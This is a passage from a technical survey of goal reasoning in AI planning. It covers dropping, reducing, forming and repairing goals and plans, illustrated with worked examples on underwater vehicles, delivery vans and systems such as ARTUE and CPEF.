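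Even with enough battery for every site, some surveys may not be worth their cost. van den Briel (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, focuses on *net benefit*, the value of the goals achieved minus the cost of the actions. If a unit of battery costs one point, the three sites have net benefits of 4, 3 and 3, so a vehicle with no budget limit should survey them all. If a unit costs two points, the net benefits are −2, −1 and 0, so the vehicle gains nothing by surveying any of them.

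*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses *minimal unsolvable subsets* to help explain the choice to the people who set the goals. These are sets of goals that the agent cannot achieve together but could achieve if any one were dropped. In the example with 7 units of battery, one set contains sites 1 and 2, and the other contains sites 1 and 3. A program can use these sets to compute the *minimal correction sets*, which resolve every conflict without dropping any goal unnecessarily. The user can then choose between dropping site 1 and dropping both sites 2 and 3, without assigning points to any goal.

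*Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) proposes finding the largest achievable set of soft goals through a series of queries about possible plans. The queries could also cover conditions that become true during a plan but are false at the end. Such queries would suit the user who asked for both holding(A) and on(A, B).

### Dropping goals from a plan already in use

Smith's method chooses the goals before the agent starts work. An agent that runs short of resources halfway through could choose again and make a new plan, but its operators may not want one. Del Toro and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft whose commands have already passed a safety check. If its resource budget shrinks, the operators may prefer skipping some commands to sending a new, unchecked sequence. The planner may therefore delete actions from the old plan, but not add or reorder them. Plan repair, by contrast,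 usually tries to still achieve all the original goals.

Under this restriction, an agent may have to give up its most valuable goal. In a small example in the paper, the first action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1. The second costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2, but the agent can perform it only after the first. With a budget of 10, the agent can perform only the first action, so it has to keep the goal worth 1 and drop the goal worth 2.

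Del Toro and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof starts from the puzzle of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Each number becomes an action whose cost and utility both equal that number. A shortened plan with a cost no higher than the target and a utility no lower than it must then contain numbers that add up to the target exactly. They also tested two exact methods for practical cases. One rewrites the task for an oversubscription planner, and the other uses integer linear programming, which represents each decision to keep or skip an action as a 1 or a 0. Integer programming performed better, and a more compact version improved the results further.

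These methods assume that the agent knows how much of a resource each action will use. An underwater vehicle can't predict its battery use exactly, because currents, cold water and growth on its hull all affect it. *Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021) describes a vehicle that revises its goals based on how much battery remains. Before the mission, a planner prepares a plan, along with a separate fragment for each goal. During the mission, the vehicle estimates its chance of completing the plan. If that chance falls below a threshold set by the user, it removes low-priority goals. If it has battery to spare, it can merge in the fragment for another goal.

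Dropping one goal can greatly improve the chance of completing the others. Suppose five surveys remain, each using 10% of the battery on average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 52% of the battery is left. If usage varies independently and follows a normal distribution, the five surveys will need 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the chance of finishing them all is about 67%. If one survey is dropped, the chance of finishing the other four is more than 99%. A user who set the threshold at 95% would lose one survey, while a user who set it at 60% would keep all five and run a one-in-three risk of a flat battery.

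Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated missions to collect scientific data. The data had value only if they reached the scientists, either by satellite or when a ship recovered the vehicle. The vehicle also earned a reward for ending the mission with battery left, and more if it finished at the agreed place. Removing goals when battery was short made missions succeed more often. Adding goals when there was battery to spare increased the reward without making failure more likely.

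On average, the method earned 93.2% as much reward per unit of battery as OPTIC, an established oversubscription planner. This is a good result for a method that changes one goal at a time without replanning from scratch. But because the figure is a ratio, a vehicle that used little battery could score well and still bring back less data.

The method works best when there are many largely independent goals, so that the vehicle can make small cuts. If it can remove only one goal, it must drop that goal after even a slight fall below the threshold, however valuable the goal is. The vehicle could later merge the removed fragment back in if a helpful current leaves it enough battery. The removal is a temporary retraction while the vehicle still has the fragment, and becomes abandonment once the vehicle has gone too far to return to the site.

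### Reducing a goal or dropping it

Oversubscription planning usually treats each goal as either achieved or not. Haddawy and Hanks distinguish trade-offs between such goals from *partial satisfaction* of a single goal. A person who asks for three library books has three goals, and would probably rather have two books than none. Delivering rocks to a depot is one goal that an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree. In their example, three tons are better than two, but anything less than two tons is useless.

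A truck that can carry only two tons should therefore reduce its goal, while one that can carry only one and a half should drop the goal and save the fuel. Always preferring erosion to retraction would send the second truck on a wasted trip, and always preferring retraction would prevent the first truck from making a worthwhile one.

The best choice also depends on what else the agent could do with the resources. Reducing a goal is better than dropping it when the reduced goal is worth more than the best other use of the resources. Suppose the underwater vehicle can make a quick survey of site 1 for 3 units of battery instead of 6. With 7 units, it could combine the quick survey with site 2. If the quick survey is worth 8 points, the total is 15, which is more than the 13 points from sites 2 and 3. If it is worth only 5, the total is 12, and the vehicle should drop site 1. The break-even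 value is 6 because the quick survey replaces site 3, which is worth 6 points and uses the same amount of battery.

Partial satisfaction also affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose a truck has a 90% chance of delivering two tons by one route and a 40% chance of delivering three by another, and delivers nothing if it fails. An agent with the all-or-nothing goal of three tons has to take the second route. But if three tons are worth 10 points and two tons are worth 7, the first route has the higher expected value, 6.3 points against 4. Haddawy and Hanks had shown earlier that maximizing the chance of achieving a goal always maximizes expected value only if every outcome has one of two values, one for success and one for failure.

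### The goal with nothing left in it

Cox and his co-authors warn that an agent must use goal operations conservatively, because a series of retractions can empty any set of goals, and a plan with no actions achieves the empty set. If the van's agent drops the three clinics from its goal one at a time, the number of states that satisfy the goal rises from one to three, then nine, then all 27, at which point the goal is satisfied even if the van stays at the depot.

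Each retraction removes only one clinic, so a rule that allows only small changes from one goal to the next would not prevent this. The agent would have to compare each new goal with the original, which it can find in the goal trajectory.

One remedy is to give each goal a value. In oversubscription planning, doing nothing is always an acceptable plan because it uses no resources, but for the underwater vehicle it scores 0 when another plan scores 13. The agent chooses the empty plan only when no other plan scores higher, as when the price of battery power doubled. Staying at the dock may then be the right decision. This protection works only if the agent cannot change the values. If it could reduce every site's value to zero, it could again justify doing nothing.

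A penalty for dropping a goal protects it more strongly. Suppose the operators have promised a client a survey of site 1 and deduct 5 points if the agent drops it. Surveying sites 2 and 3 now scores 13 − 5 = 8, so the agent keeps site 1 and scores 10. A penalty can also make an agent persist too long. With the doubled price of battery power and no budget limit, a penalty of 3 points for each dropped site would lead the agent to survey all three at a net loss, because dropping them would lose even more points.

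The engineer can also require a reason for each retraction, such as a shortage of cold boxes. This resembles Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's logical theory of intention, in which an agent may drop a goal only under certain conditions, such as when it believes the goal is impossible. With two cold boxes, the agent would have a reason to drop one clinic. The remaining goal needs only two cold deliveries, so the agent would have no reason to drop another.

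This works only if the agent rechecks the reason before each retraction. With "choose", a separate retraction for each clinic would fail like the three weakening transformations. All three would apply at once, and the agent would reach the empty goal in a single pass.

The reason also has to be unlikely to arise by accident. Running out of planning time is too weak a reason, since the goal may still be achievable. A calculation that shows a shortage, such as three cold deliveries but only two cold boxes, is better. But the calculation doesn't determine which clinic the van should leave out, so the agent still needs values, or a person's decision, to choose.

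## Forming a new goal

An agent can generalize, replace, postpone or drop a goal only if it already has one, but it can form a new goal when it has none. Suppose a dispatching agent has no deliveries to arrange when a sensor reports smoke in the depot's storeroom. The agent can adopt the goal of getting the fire put out, although nobody asked it to and the goal is not a changed version of any other. It has to derive the new goal from the state of the world and its own knowledge.

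### New goals and subgoals

Ordinary planners also add subgoals, such as holding(A) to achieve on(A, B). Cox, in the workshop collection edited by Aha and colleagues, distinguishes these subgoals from goals that a person supplies and from goals that an agent creates by interpreting events.

In an example from *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* (Paisner, Cox and colleagues, 2014), a fire at a construction site threatens the building materials, so a planner adds the subgoal of putting it out and then goes back to building. When a second fire soon follows, the agent may suspect arson and form a new goal of having the arsonist in jail. A planner working backward from the finished house would never arrive at that goal, because no building action has "the arsonist is in jail" as a precondition.

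One way to tell a new goal from a subgoal is to cancel the original goal and see whether the added one still has a purpose. If the owner cancels the house, the subgoal of saving the bricks lapses because nobody needs them. There is still reason to catch the arsonist, who remains a danger to other buildings.

### From a broken expectation to a goal

Goal-driven autonomy is a step-by-step procedure for forming new goals. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented it together with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). A truck stuck in mud, adapted from an example in Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, would take the agent through five steps:

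1. Expectation: the next action is to drive from the depot to a bridge, so the agent predicts that the truck will be at the bridge.
2. Discrepancy: the wheels turn, but the truck's position does not change.
3. Explanation: the agent looks for a cause. Mud would account for the discrepancy, and so would a broken axle, so the agent may first need a goal of finding out which it is.
4. New goal: the agent forms the goal of removing the cause. If the cause is mud, the goal is to have the truck out of it.
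5. Selection: the agent compares the new goal with the others on its agenda. It suspends the delivery, backs the truck out, plans a route around the mud and resumes the delivery.

Whether "out of the mud" is a new goal or a subgoal depends on how the engineer described driving. If the driving operator has the precondition "not stuck", it is a subgoal that a planner can find by working backward. If the engineer never thought of mud, it is a new goal that the agent has to get from its explanation.

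The procedure also depends on which facts the agent compares with its predictions. Suppose the truck has to switch on several beacons, and it can drive only on roads that are free of mud. Four kinds of check, all described by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, would respond differently to the same events:

| What the agent checks | Someone switches off an earlier beacon | Mud on a road it will not use | Mud on a road it needs later |
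|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the last action and preconditions of the next | Missed | Ignored | Missed for now |
| The whole predicted state | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| The combined effects of its actions so far | Noticed | Ignored | Missed |
| Everything the rest of the plan and the goal require | Noticed | Ignored | Noticed |

The agent computes the last of these by working backward from the goal. For each action, it removes the atoms that the action will make true and adds the action's preconditions. This check seems the best of the four, but it needs a complete plan and a known goal. It also misses changes that would help the agent. If a shorter road opens, nothing that the plan requires has become false, so the agent has no discrepancy to explain.

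An agent does not always need a new goal when it finds a discrepancy. In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues try to separate harmless anomalies from real problems. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues list when an agent needs no new goal as an open question.

Even a correct explanation may suggest several goals. In Cox's workshop paper, loaded aircraft sit at an airport because the workers are on strike over low pay and bad conditions. Management could raise pay, improve conditions, bring in replacement workers or persuade the strikers that conditions are fine. Cox suggests that the agent ask what changed. The workers used to unload aircraft for the same pay, so the agent should look at the conditions. He adds that the agent should not choose by estimating the cost of a plan for each option, because it would then be planning before it had formed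 a goal. But an agent that ignores those costs may form a goal it lacks the resources to achieve.

### Tests against agents with fixed goals

*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) compares a planner that has a goal reasoner with two alternatives. The first planned only once, before starting, and the second replanned, but always for the initial goal. The tests used a Navy training simulation and a strategy game called Battle of Survival.

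In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml report that the agent lacked important information in each of the three game scenarios. In one, a titanium deposit could be closer than the one it knew about. In another, enemy units stayed hidden until they attacked, when it was too late to deploy defences. In the third, blocked paths made some goals unachievable. They found that the agent with the goal reasoner did better in all three.

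These scenarios put an agent with a fixed goal at a disadvantage. An agent told to harvest a particular deposit cannot benefit from finding a closer one. If it were told to collect as much titanium as possible, it could switch deposits by ordinary replanning. The results are stronger evidence for changing a poor goal than for having a separate component to change it.

Paisner and colleagues tested goal formation in a version of the blocks world where an agent built on the MIDCA architecture stacks blocks into towers and puts a triangular roof on each. A hidden arsonist has a 40% chance of setting a block on fire at each step until the agent catches him. Three versions of the agent ran for 1,000 steps each and scored one point for every block that was not burning when they completed its tower.

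| Source of the agent's goals | Response to fire | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of building goals | None | About 238 |
| Rules learned from examples | Puts out each fire | 367 |
| The same rules, plus explanations of events | Arrests the arsonist | 584 |

The first agent completed the most towers, but most of them were on fire. The third completed nearly as many, with almost no fires. Paisner and colleagues describe the third agent's score of 584 as 245.4% better than the baseline. They also describe a score of 367 as a 54.2% improvement, which implies a baseline of 238, so 584 is 245.4% of the baseline, or about 145% better. The researchers report no repeated runs or measure of spread, and they call the results preliminary.

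The arrest helped so much partly because the run was long. A fire started every two and a half steps on average and took one action to put out, so an arrest that took 20 actions would need about 50 steps to save as many actions as it used. Near the end of the run, it would use more than it saved. The third agent also knew from the start that arsonists cause fires, and its world contained one. If faulty wiring had caused the fires, the agent would have searched for an arsonist when there was none.

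### What makes a new goal worth having

In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox argues that the classical triple (Σ, s₀, g) describes a puzzle rather than a problem, because it leaves out the reason for the goal g. Stacking block A on block B for no purpose is a puzzle. Putting a roof on a house solves a problem because rain would otherwise ruin the contents, but a half-built house without a roof is not yet a problem if the owner's possessions are safe elsewhere.

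Cox defines a problem as a situation that threatens an agent's ability to choose its actions or to achieve goals it has now or might form later. For example, a declining neighbourhood is a problem even for a homeowner with no plans to sell, because it would make selling harder.

In his formal version, the problem does not include a goal. The agent receives the observed state, the expected state, its background knowledge and its history. It must return a triple (χ, g′, π), where χ is an explanation that links the situation to the loss of choice, g′ is a new goal that the explanation justifies, and π is a plan for that goal.

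The justification for a new goal depends heavily on whose choices count, as the example of the mine-clearing underwater vehicle shows. When the vehicle finds a mine inside the shipping lane, it explains that ships could hit the mine and forms the goal of clearing it. Earlier, it formed the goal of avoiding a mine outside the lane, even though its explanation was that this mine posed no problem for shipping. That goal makes sense only if the mine threatens the vehicle itself, which the explanation does not mention.

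Opportunities are harder to fit into Cox's definition. Suppose a survey vehicle with battery to spare passes an uncharted wreck. Leaving the wreck alone threatens none of the vehicle's goals, so the definition gives it no reason to form the goal of photographing it. Cox could reply that the vehicle will lose the chance once it moves on, but the same is true of every rock it passes. The wreck differs from the rocks because somebody would value the picture, and the vehicle can determine this only if it has a record of what people value.

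Other opportunities don't require a new goal. If a spare cold box becomes available while cold(3) is waiting on the van's agenda, the agent only has to resume that goal. Cox's workshop paper does mention opportunities alongside threats, and says that an agent should judge both in the context of its interests. A definition based on interests would cover the wreck, but much of the justification would then have to come from whoever specified those interests.

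### Planning ahead without forming goals

Wheeler Ruml and his co-authors argue that an agent does not need a separate component for forming goals. In their alternative, the agent has one permanent objective, such as minimizing cost, and a planner that allows for what it cannot see. They use *hindsight optimization*, which chooses each action as follows:

1. Generate a sample of possible worlds that fit what the agent has observed.
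2. For each available action, work out the cheapest way to continue in each of those worlds, up to a fixed number of steps ahead.
3. Average the total costs for each action, and take the action with the lowest average.

Suppose an agent can drive a truck along a main road in two hours or take a shortcut that takes one hour when dry and six when muddy. If the shortcut is muddy in one of ten sampled worlds, it averages 1.5 hours, so the agent takes it. After news of rain, the shortcut might be muddy in three of the ten. Its average rises to 2.5 hours, so the agent now avoids the mud by taking the main road, though it has not formed a goal of avoiding mud.

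Paredes and Ruml built a small grid world with versions of the three game scenarios. A harvester earned 50 points for each delivery of food, and lost one point per move and 10 for meeting an enemy. In a single run of the first scenario, the harvester was heading for food at position 7 when it found some at position 4 and took that home instead. The planner behaved similarly in all ten versions of the second scenario, and in the illustrated case it sent a defender along before any enemy appeared. In a single run of the third, the planner gave up on food behind obstacles and went for another source. These runs show that such a planner can shift its behaviour, but they include no scores for competing agents.

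A later experiment did compare hindsight optimization with other agents. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023), a Navy ship had to protect four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a 7 × 7 grid. The penalty was 1 point for each move, 20 for a damaged cargo ship and 80 for a destroyed one. Over 200 random worlds, with three trials of 30 steps in each, hindsight optimization had a lower average penalty than agents that stood still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or went to the aid of ships under attack. Only an agent that could see every submarine did better. Under hindsight optimization, the ship also began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal.

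McKenney and Ruml also dispute the claim by Molineaux and colleagues that each of ARTUE's components is necessary. They point out that removing a carburettor stops an engine, but an engine designed for fuel injection does not need one. Similarly, ARTUE may do worse without its goal reasoner even though a different design could work without one.

Defenders of explicit goals can reply that the experiment did not test ARTUE itself. It compared hindsight optimization with agents similar to the ones ARTUE had been tested against, so it does not show whether ARTUE or hindsight optimization is better. They can also reply that people supplied the penalties and the model of how submarines move. The 80-point penalty for losing a cargo ship already encodes the goal of protecting them, and the planner would not prepare for a kind of event missing from its model. ARTUE has a similar weakness, however,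 because it relies on hand-written principles to turn explanations into goals.

Hindsight optimization also undervalues gathering information. It plans within each sampled world as if the agent knew everything about that world, so inspecting a stuck truck seems no more useful than idling for the same time. An agent that can form the goal of learning why the truck is stuck avoids this mistake. Other planners can avoid it too, and McKenney and Ruml name some that could replace theirs.

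Explicit goals are most useful when people have to supervise the agent. An operator can read the goal "clear the second mine", check the explanation and refuse permission. A list of average costs for the next move is harder to assess. Paredes and Ruml also concede that one planner may not be able to handle very large problems. They suggest using several levels of planning, where a high-level action such as "rescue survivors" could become the goal of a lower-level planner. Such a system would have explicit goals again, but a planner would produce them and could compare their costs, which would help with the choice in the airport strike.

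### When new goals crowd out the given ones

An agent can form a goal in response to new information without explaining it. The second agent in the arson experiment used a rule, learned from just four training examples, that turned "this block is on fire" into the goal of putting the fire out. Such a rule is quick, but it creates a goal every time its condition holds, and each new goal competes with the given ones for the agent's time.

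In that experiment, goals about fire always outranked goals about building. If each fire took one action to put out, a 40% chance of fire at each step meant the agent would spend up to about 40% of its actions on fires. Paisner and colleagues chose 40% so that fires would matter without preventing progress on the towers. If a fire had started at every step, the agent could have spent the whole run putting out fires.

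New goals have an advantage in this competition because engineers often write the rules for forming them with emergencies in mind, and so rank them high. The given goals stay at the same rank as new emergencies arrive. Suppose a van has eight hours for deliveries that take six, and its agent forms a goal to help whenever a clinic reports a shortage. If each call takes an hour, the van can answer two and still finish its deliveries. Five calls would leave three hours, enough for only half the deliveries. Each call may be more urgent than any one delivery, so the agent could abandon half its assignment even though each choice was defensible.

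The agent could instead compare what each new goal would gain with what the given goals would lose, if someone has recorded the goals' value. It could also reserve six hours for the deliveries and ask the dispatcher before using any of that time for anything else. When the alarms have a common cause, removing it may take less time than answering them all. Arresting the arsonist also interrupted the building work, but the agent could return to its towers afterwards.

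## Repairing the plan or changing the goal

Most failures do not require a new goal. Suppose a van is on its way to supply clinics 1, 2 and 3, in that order, when a flood closes the road between clinics 2 and 3. The agent has four main ways to respond:

| Response | What it keeps | What the van might do |
|---|---|---|
| Revise expectations | The goal and the plan | Expect the water to drop in time, and allow an extra half hour |
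| Repair the plan | The goal and most of the plan | Take a detour from clinic 2 to clinic 3 |
| Plan again from scratch | The goal | Visit the clinics in a different order |
| Change the goal | Any parts of the plan that still help | Skip clinic 3 |

Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, give a similar list and add deferral. In their example, a vehicle has to reach a certain point, staying close to a preferred path if possible and always inside a larger box. When an unexpected current pushes it off the path, the agent can widen the limits of what it considers normal and ignore any later drift within them. It can repair the plan by allowing more time, or plan again if it finds an obstacle on the way. It can also postpone the trip or adopt another goal.

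Widening the limits does not bring the vehicle closer to its destination. An agent that widened them after every surprise might not notice it was in trouble until it reached the edge of the box.

An engineer could have the agent try the four responses in order, because each keeps less than the one before. The agent would then change its goal only after failing to find any plan for the original one.

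### How CPEF repaired air-campaign plans

CPEF, the air-campaign system from SRI International, relied on the second response. *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000) describes how a user gave the program a set of air objectives, which it broke down into missions through as many as 25 levels of detail. The finished plans contained several thousand nodes, and CPEF could generate one in less than a minute.

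People would fly the missions, so the program could only track the plan from reports, which might arrive late or not at all. It used *monitors*, rules that pair an event with a response:

| Type of monitor | What it watches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Part of the plan going wrong | If an attack misses a critical set of air-defence targets, adapt the plan |
| Knowledge | Information needed for a decision | Wait for the weather update before choosing the aircraft |
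| Assumption | A change in a fact on which the plan rests | If a new threat appears, add missions to counter it |

CPEF created many assumption monitors automatically by collecting the conditions that had made each choice in the plan suitable. It left out conditions that could not change, such as geography, and those that an earlier step would bring about. Depending on the condition, a violation led to an alert for the user, a repair or a standard procedure.

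Most planners at the time recognized two types of failure. In a precondition failure, the agent cannot begin an action, as when a ship cannot dock because an ally has not approved its transit. In an action failure, the agent carries out the action but it does not have the intended effect, as when a mission misses its target. CPEF added two more:

- An *aggregate failure* occurs when too many actions in a group fail. Air planners often schedule spare missions, so one miss may not matter.
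- An *unattributable failure* occurs when every action has succeeded but someone still judges the plan inadequate. For example, a commander might decide that the enemy's air defences are still too strong, although every mission against them hit its target.

An unattributable failure is like the town-centre example, where the plan achieves its stated goal but not its purpose. CPEF relied on a person to notice such failures.

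To repair a plan, the program did the following:

1. Find the task at the root of the failure.
2. Remove everything below that task in the hierarchy.
3. Look for a new way to carry out the task.
4. If there is none, move up to the parent task and repeat.

CPEF had four ways to protect a threatened place, including patrolling over it and patrolling at the border. If the border patrol became impossible, the program could go back to the task of protecting the place and choose to patrol over it instead. The rest of the plan would stay the same, and people could continue with the unaffected parts during the repair. Myers wanted repairs to change as little as possible, partly because redirecting people can be expensive.

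The user's objectives stayed fixed, but the crews at the border would now guard a different place. The higher in the hierarchy the program had to go, the more people could receive new goals.

CPEF could also add work that no air objective required. In its main demonstration, it sent a rescue mission after a report of a downed pilot, while the campaign continued. Later, when too many missions against missile sites failed, the program began repairing the plan. The user could advise it to attack the sites again or to find a plan that did not need that airspace.

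These demonstrations show that the parts worked together, but not how much repair would help in a real campaign. The developers could not test CPEF in operations, and their own simulator did not model the battlefield. It only generated a success or failure for each action, at rates the user set. They planned to use the simulator to measure the value of repair, but the wider programme ended early.

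### Repair can be harder than planning

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that reusing most of an old plan is not guaranteed to save computing time. They considered a planner that is given an old plan, a new task and a number k, and must determine whether some plan for the new task keeps at least k steps of the old one. In one version of the problem, the planner may delete old steps and insert new ones anywhere, but must keep the remaining old steps in order.

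If k is zero, the planner does not have to keep any of the old plan, so the problem is ordinary planning. Modifying a plan therefore cannot be easier than planning in the worst case. In general the two are equally hard, since both are PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

For some restricted types of task, modifying a plan is harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler found a type for which planning is easy but keeping as many old steps as possible is NP-complete, even if the initial state has not changed and the new goal differs from the old one by a single atom. An ordinary planner can stop at the first plan that works, but a planner that has to keep as many steps as possible must also rule out plans that would keep more.

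A planner cannot avoid this work by first finding the largest reusable part of the old plan and then filling in the gaps, because finding that part is PSPACE-hard, that is, at least as hard as planning itself. If the planner may keep any amount of the old plan, the extra difficulty disappears, but reusing the plan is still not guaranteed to save work.

These are worst-case results, and repair may still be faster on typical problems. But they distinguish repairing a plan to save time from repairing it to preserve its steps. If the only aim is to save time, a planner should reuse whatever is convenient. Nebel and Koehler concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only when there is a penalty for not carrying out steps already planned.

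### Plan stability

Changing a plan can have such a cost if other people are relying on it. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one, and called this property *stability*. They measured it by comparing the actions in the two plans. The distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is the number of actions removed plus the number added:

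D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

A smaller distance means greater stability. The van's original plan has six actions, a drive to each clinic and a delivery at each. Suppose that the agent learns of the flood before the van leaves the depot, and that a detour from clinic 2 to clinic 3 goes through a village.

| New plan | Actions removed | Actions added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from clinic 2 to clinic 3 through the village | 1 | 2 | 3 |
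| Visit the clinics in the order 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Skip clinic 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The plan that skips clinic 3 is the most stable of the three, but it is the only one that fails to achieve the original goal. An agent should therefore use stability to choose between plans for the same goal, and decide whether to change the goal on other grounds. The measure also ignores order, so two plans with the same actions in a different order have a distance of zero, even if every clinic gets its van later than expected.

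Fox and colleagues built a repair method on LPG, an existing planner, and compared it with planning from scratch. Repair produced more stable plans and could produce them more efficiently. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites their results on DriverLog-Time, a transport benchmark, where repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. Changes to the first step are likely to be especially disruptive because people may already have prepared for it.

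These results are consistent with the worst-case proofs, because the repair method did not have to find the closest possible plan and the benchmarks did not have to include the hardest cases. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents what it describes as the first method guaranteed to find a plan as close as possible to the old one. The method rewrites the repair problem in a form that an ordinary planner can solve. The proofs imply that such a guarantee can require a lot of computation in the worst case.

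The definition of repair also differs between methods. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines three algorithms for hierarchical planners, which break large tasks into smaller ones as CPEF did. The algorithms accept overlapping but different sets of repaired plans. REWRITE uses a much more restrictive definition than the other two, so it may find no repair for a plan that another algorithm can fix.

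The algorithms also differ in how they backtrack from a dead end. A planner can undo its most recent choice first, or jump straight back to the choice that caused the dead end. If the agent treats failure to find a repair as a reason to change its goal, the repair algorithm it uses can affect which goals it gives up.

### Excuses: changing the starting state

When no plan exists, an agent can look for a change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) call such a change an *excuse*. The van cannot make three cold deliveries with two cold boxes, so a suitable excuse would be a third cold box at the depot.

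An excuse is a hypothetical change to the initial state, while a goal transformation changes the goal. The excuse identifies what is missing and leaves the clinics' orders as they were, but the van still has two boxes.

The agent cannot make the excuse true with its own actions, because the task would then have been solvable from the start. But someone else might be able to. For example, the dispatcher could borrow a box from another depot, or discover that a box listed as broken works.

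Some excuses are useless because they assume part of the goal. For example, the van's task would also be solvable if clinic 3 had already received its cold delivery. This is like replacing a hard goal with the empty one. An agent that looks for excuses therefore needs a rule against assuming the goal, and it should prefer small changes that somebody could actually make.

Other tasks have no excuse. For example, the agent can't reach the goal on(A, B) ∧ on(B, A) from any initial state, so it has to change the goal or give it up.

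An excuse is often worth reporting before the agent changes a goal. If the dispatcher can borrow a third box in ten minutes, clinic 3 doesn't have to go without. If the nearest box is a day away, the agent can ask which clinic should go without.

### When the original goal is still achievable

An agent that changes its goal only when every plan fails can waste resources. Suppose clinic 3 has ordered 100 doses of vaccine, worth 10 points. After the flood, the van can still deliver them all by a long detour that costs 7 points, for a net gain of 3. A motorcycle courier could carry 60 doses, worth 6 points, across a footbridge at a cost of 1 point, for a net gain of 5.

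| Choice | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of 100 doses and repair the plan | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Lower the goal to 60 doses | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Lowering the goal is better by 2 points, although the agent could still achieve the original. The last 40 doses are worth 4 points, but including them in the goal would subtract 6. Oversubscription planners make the same kind of comparison when they maximize net benefit.

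The better choice depends on when the agent decides. If the van has already driven half of the detour, the remaining cost is 3.5, so finishing the delivery has a net value of 6.5 and the agent should keep its goal. The 3.5 points already spent do not count, because the agent cannot recover them. The original goal becomes better once its remaining cost falls below 5.

Changing the goal may itself lose points. If cancelling the van and briefing a courier loses more than 2 points, the agent should keep its original goal. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* proposes a theory of such thresholds, and criticizes earlier work for leaving out the salvage value of the current plan and the value of stability. It also describes recent agents with guards against constantly switching plans. Such a guard might require an advantage of at least 3 points before any change, in which case the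 agent would keep the goal of 100 doses.

Cox and his co-authors called the choice between changing the plan and changing the goal a hard decision and did not resolve it. Kondrakunta and colleagues' later rules do not compare changing the goal with repairing the plan either.

Roberts and colleagues had already proposed a framework that covers both repairing the plan and changing the goal. Their agent keeps a table of its goals, including each goal's priority and the quality of its current plan. It chooses the response with the highest expected total reward, Σ γᵗ rewₜ, where rewₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent knows the rewards and the probability of each outcome, an optimal policy exists. Otherwise, the agent has to learn these values.

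The discount alone can favour easier goals. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is six steps away counts as about 5.3, while a reward of 6 that is one step away counts as 5.4. The agent would choose the goal with the smaller reward even if there were no penalty for the actions in either plan.

The table also includes *inertia*, a bias against changing a goal's status because of earlier commitments. Inertia can prevent disruption, but it depends partly on the resources already committed to the goal, and resources the agent cannot recover are a poor reason to continue.

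### Changing someone else's goal

By these numbers, sending 60 doses is the better choice, but the clinic ordered 100. Whether the agent may send fewer depends partly on where the numbers came from. Sending 60 follows the clinic's instructions if the clinic supplied the values and asked for whatever was worth the cost. But if the agent estimated the values itself, sending 60 replaces the clinic's judgement with the agent's.

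The net value also combines different people's gains and losses. If the depot pays for transport, lowering the goal saves the depot 6 points, but the clinic loses 4. The total improves by 2, yet the clinic is worse off and could reasonably object.

Roberts and colleagues separate the constraints that an operator or another process gives the agent from those the agent adds while working out what to do. An engineer could use this distinction to decide when the agent needs permission. The agent could freely change a departure time it chose itself, but would have to ask before changing the number of doses. Similarly, in CPEF the program rearranged the missions while the user set the objectives.

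Asking is worth some delay because the agent may have misjudged the smaller goal. Suppose there is an 80% chance that 60 doses are worth 6 points, and a 20% chance that they are worth nothing because the clinic needs all 100 for a trial. Sending 60 without asking has an expected net value of 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 points, which is better than the 3 points from the detour. If the agent asks first, it can send 60 doses when they are useful and take the detour when they are not. This raises the expected net value to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 points, so the agent should ask if doing so reduces the value by less than 0.8 points.

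Sometimes the agent cannot ask its operator what to do. Roberts and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that detects a ship nearby while measuring the salinity of the water. It might need to contact the ship, hide from it, or abandon the measurements and return to warn its operator. It has little contact with the operator at sea, so it has to decide for itself.

Operators can decide in advance which goals the agent may change and by how much. For example, the clinic could agree to accept any delivery of at least 50 doses if a road is closed. Such permissions cover only situations that people foresee.

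Without permission or a way to ask, the agent should compare the two possible mistakes. If it takes the detour when 60 doses would have been useful, it loses 2 points. If it sends 60 doses when they are worthless, it loses 4 points, because its net value is −1 instead of 3. On these figures, it should keep the original goal unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the clinic can use the smaller delivery.

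## Logical theories of when goals may change

An agent can weigh 60 doses against 100 only if somebody has put values on them. Logicians have instead looked for rules that determine, mainly from an agent's beliefs, which goals it may keep, adopt or drop.

### Persistent goals

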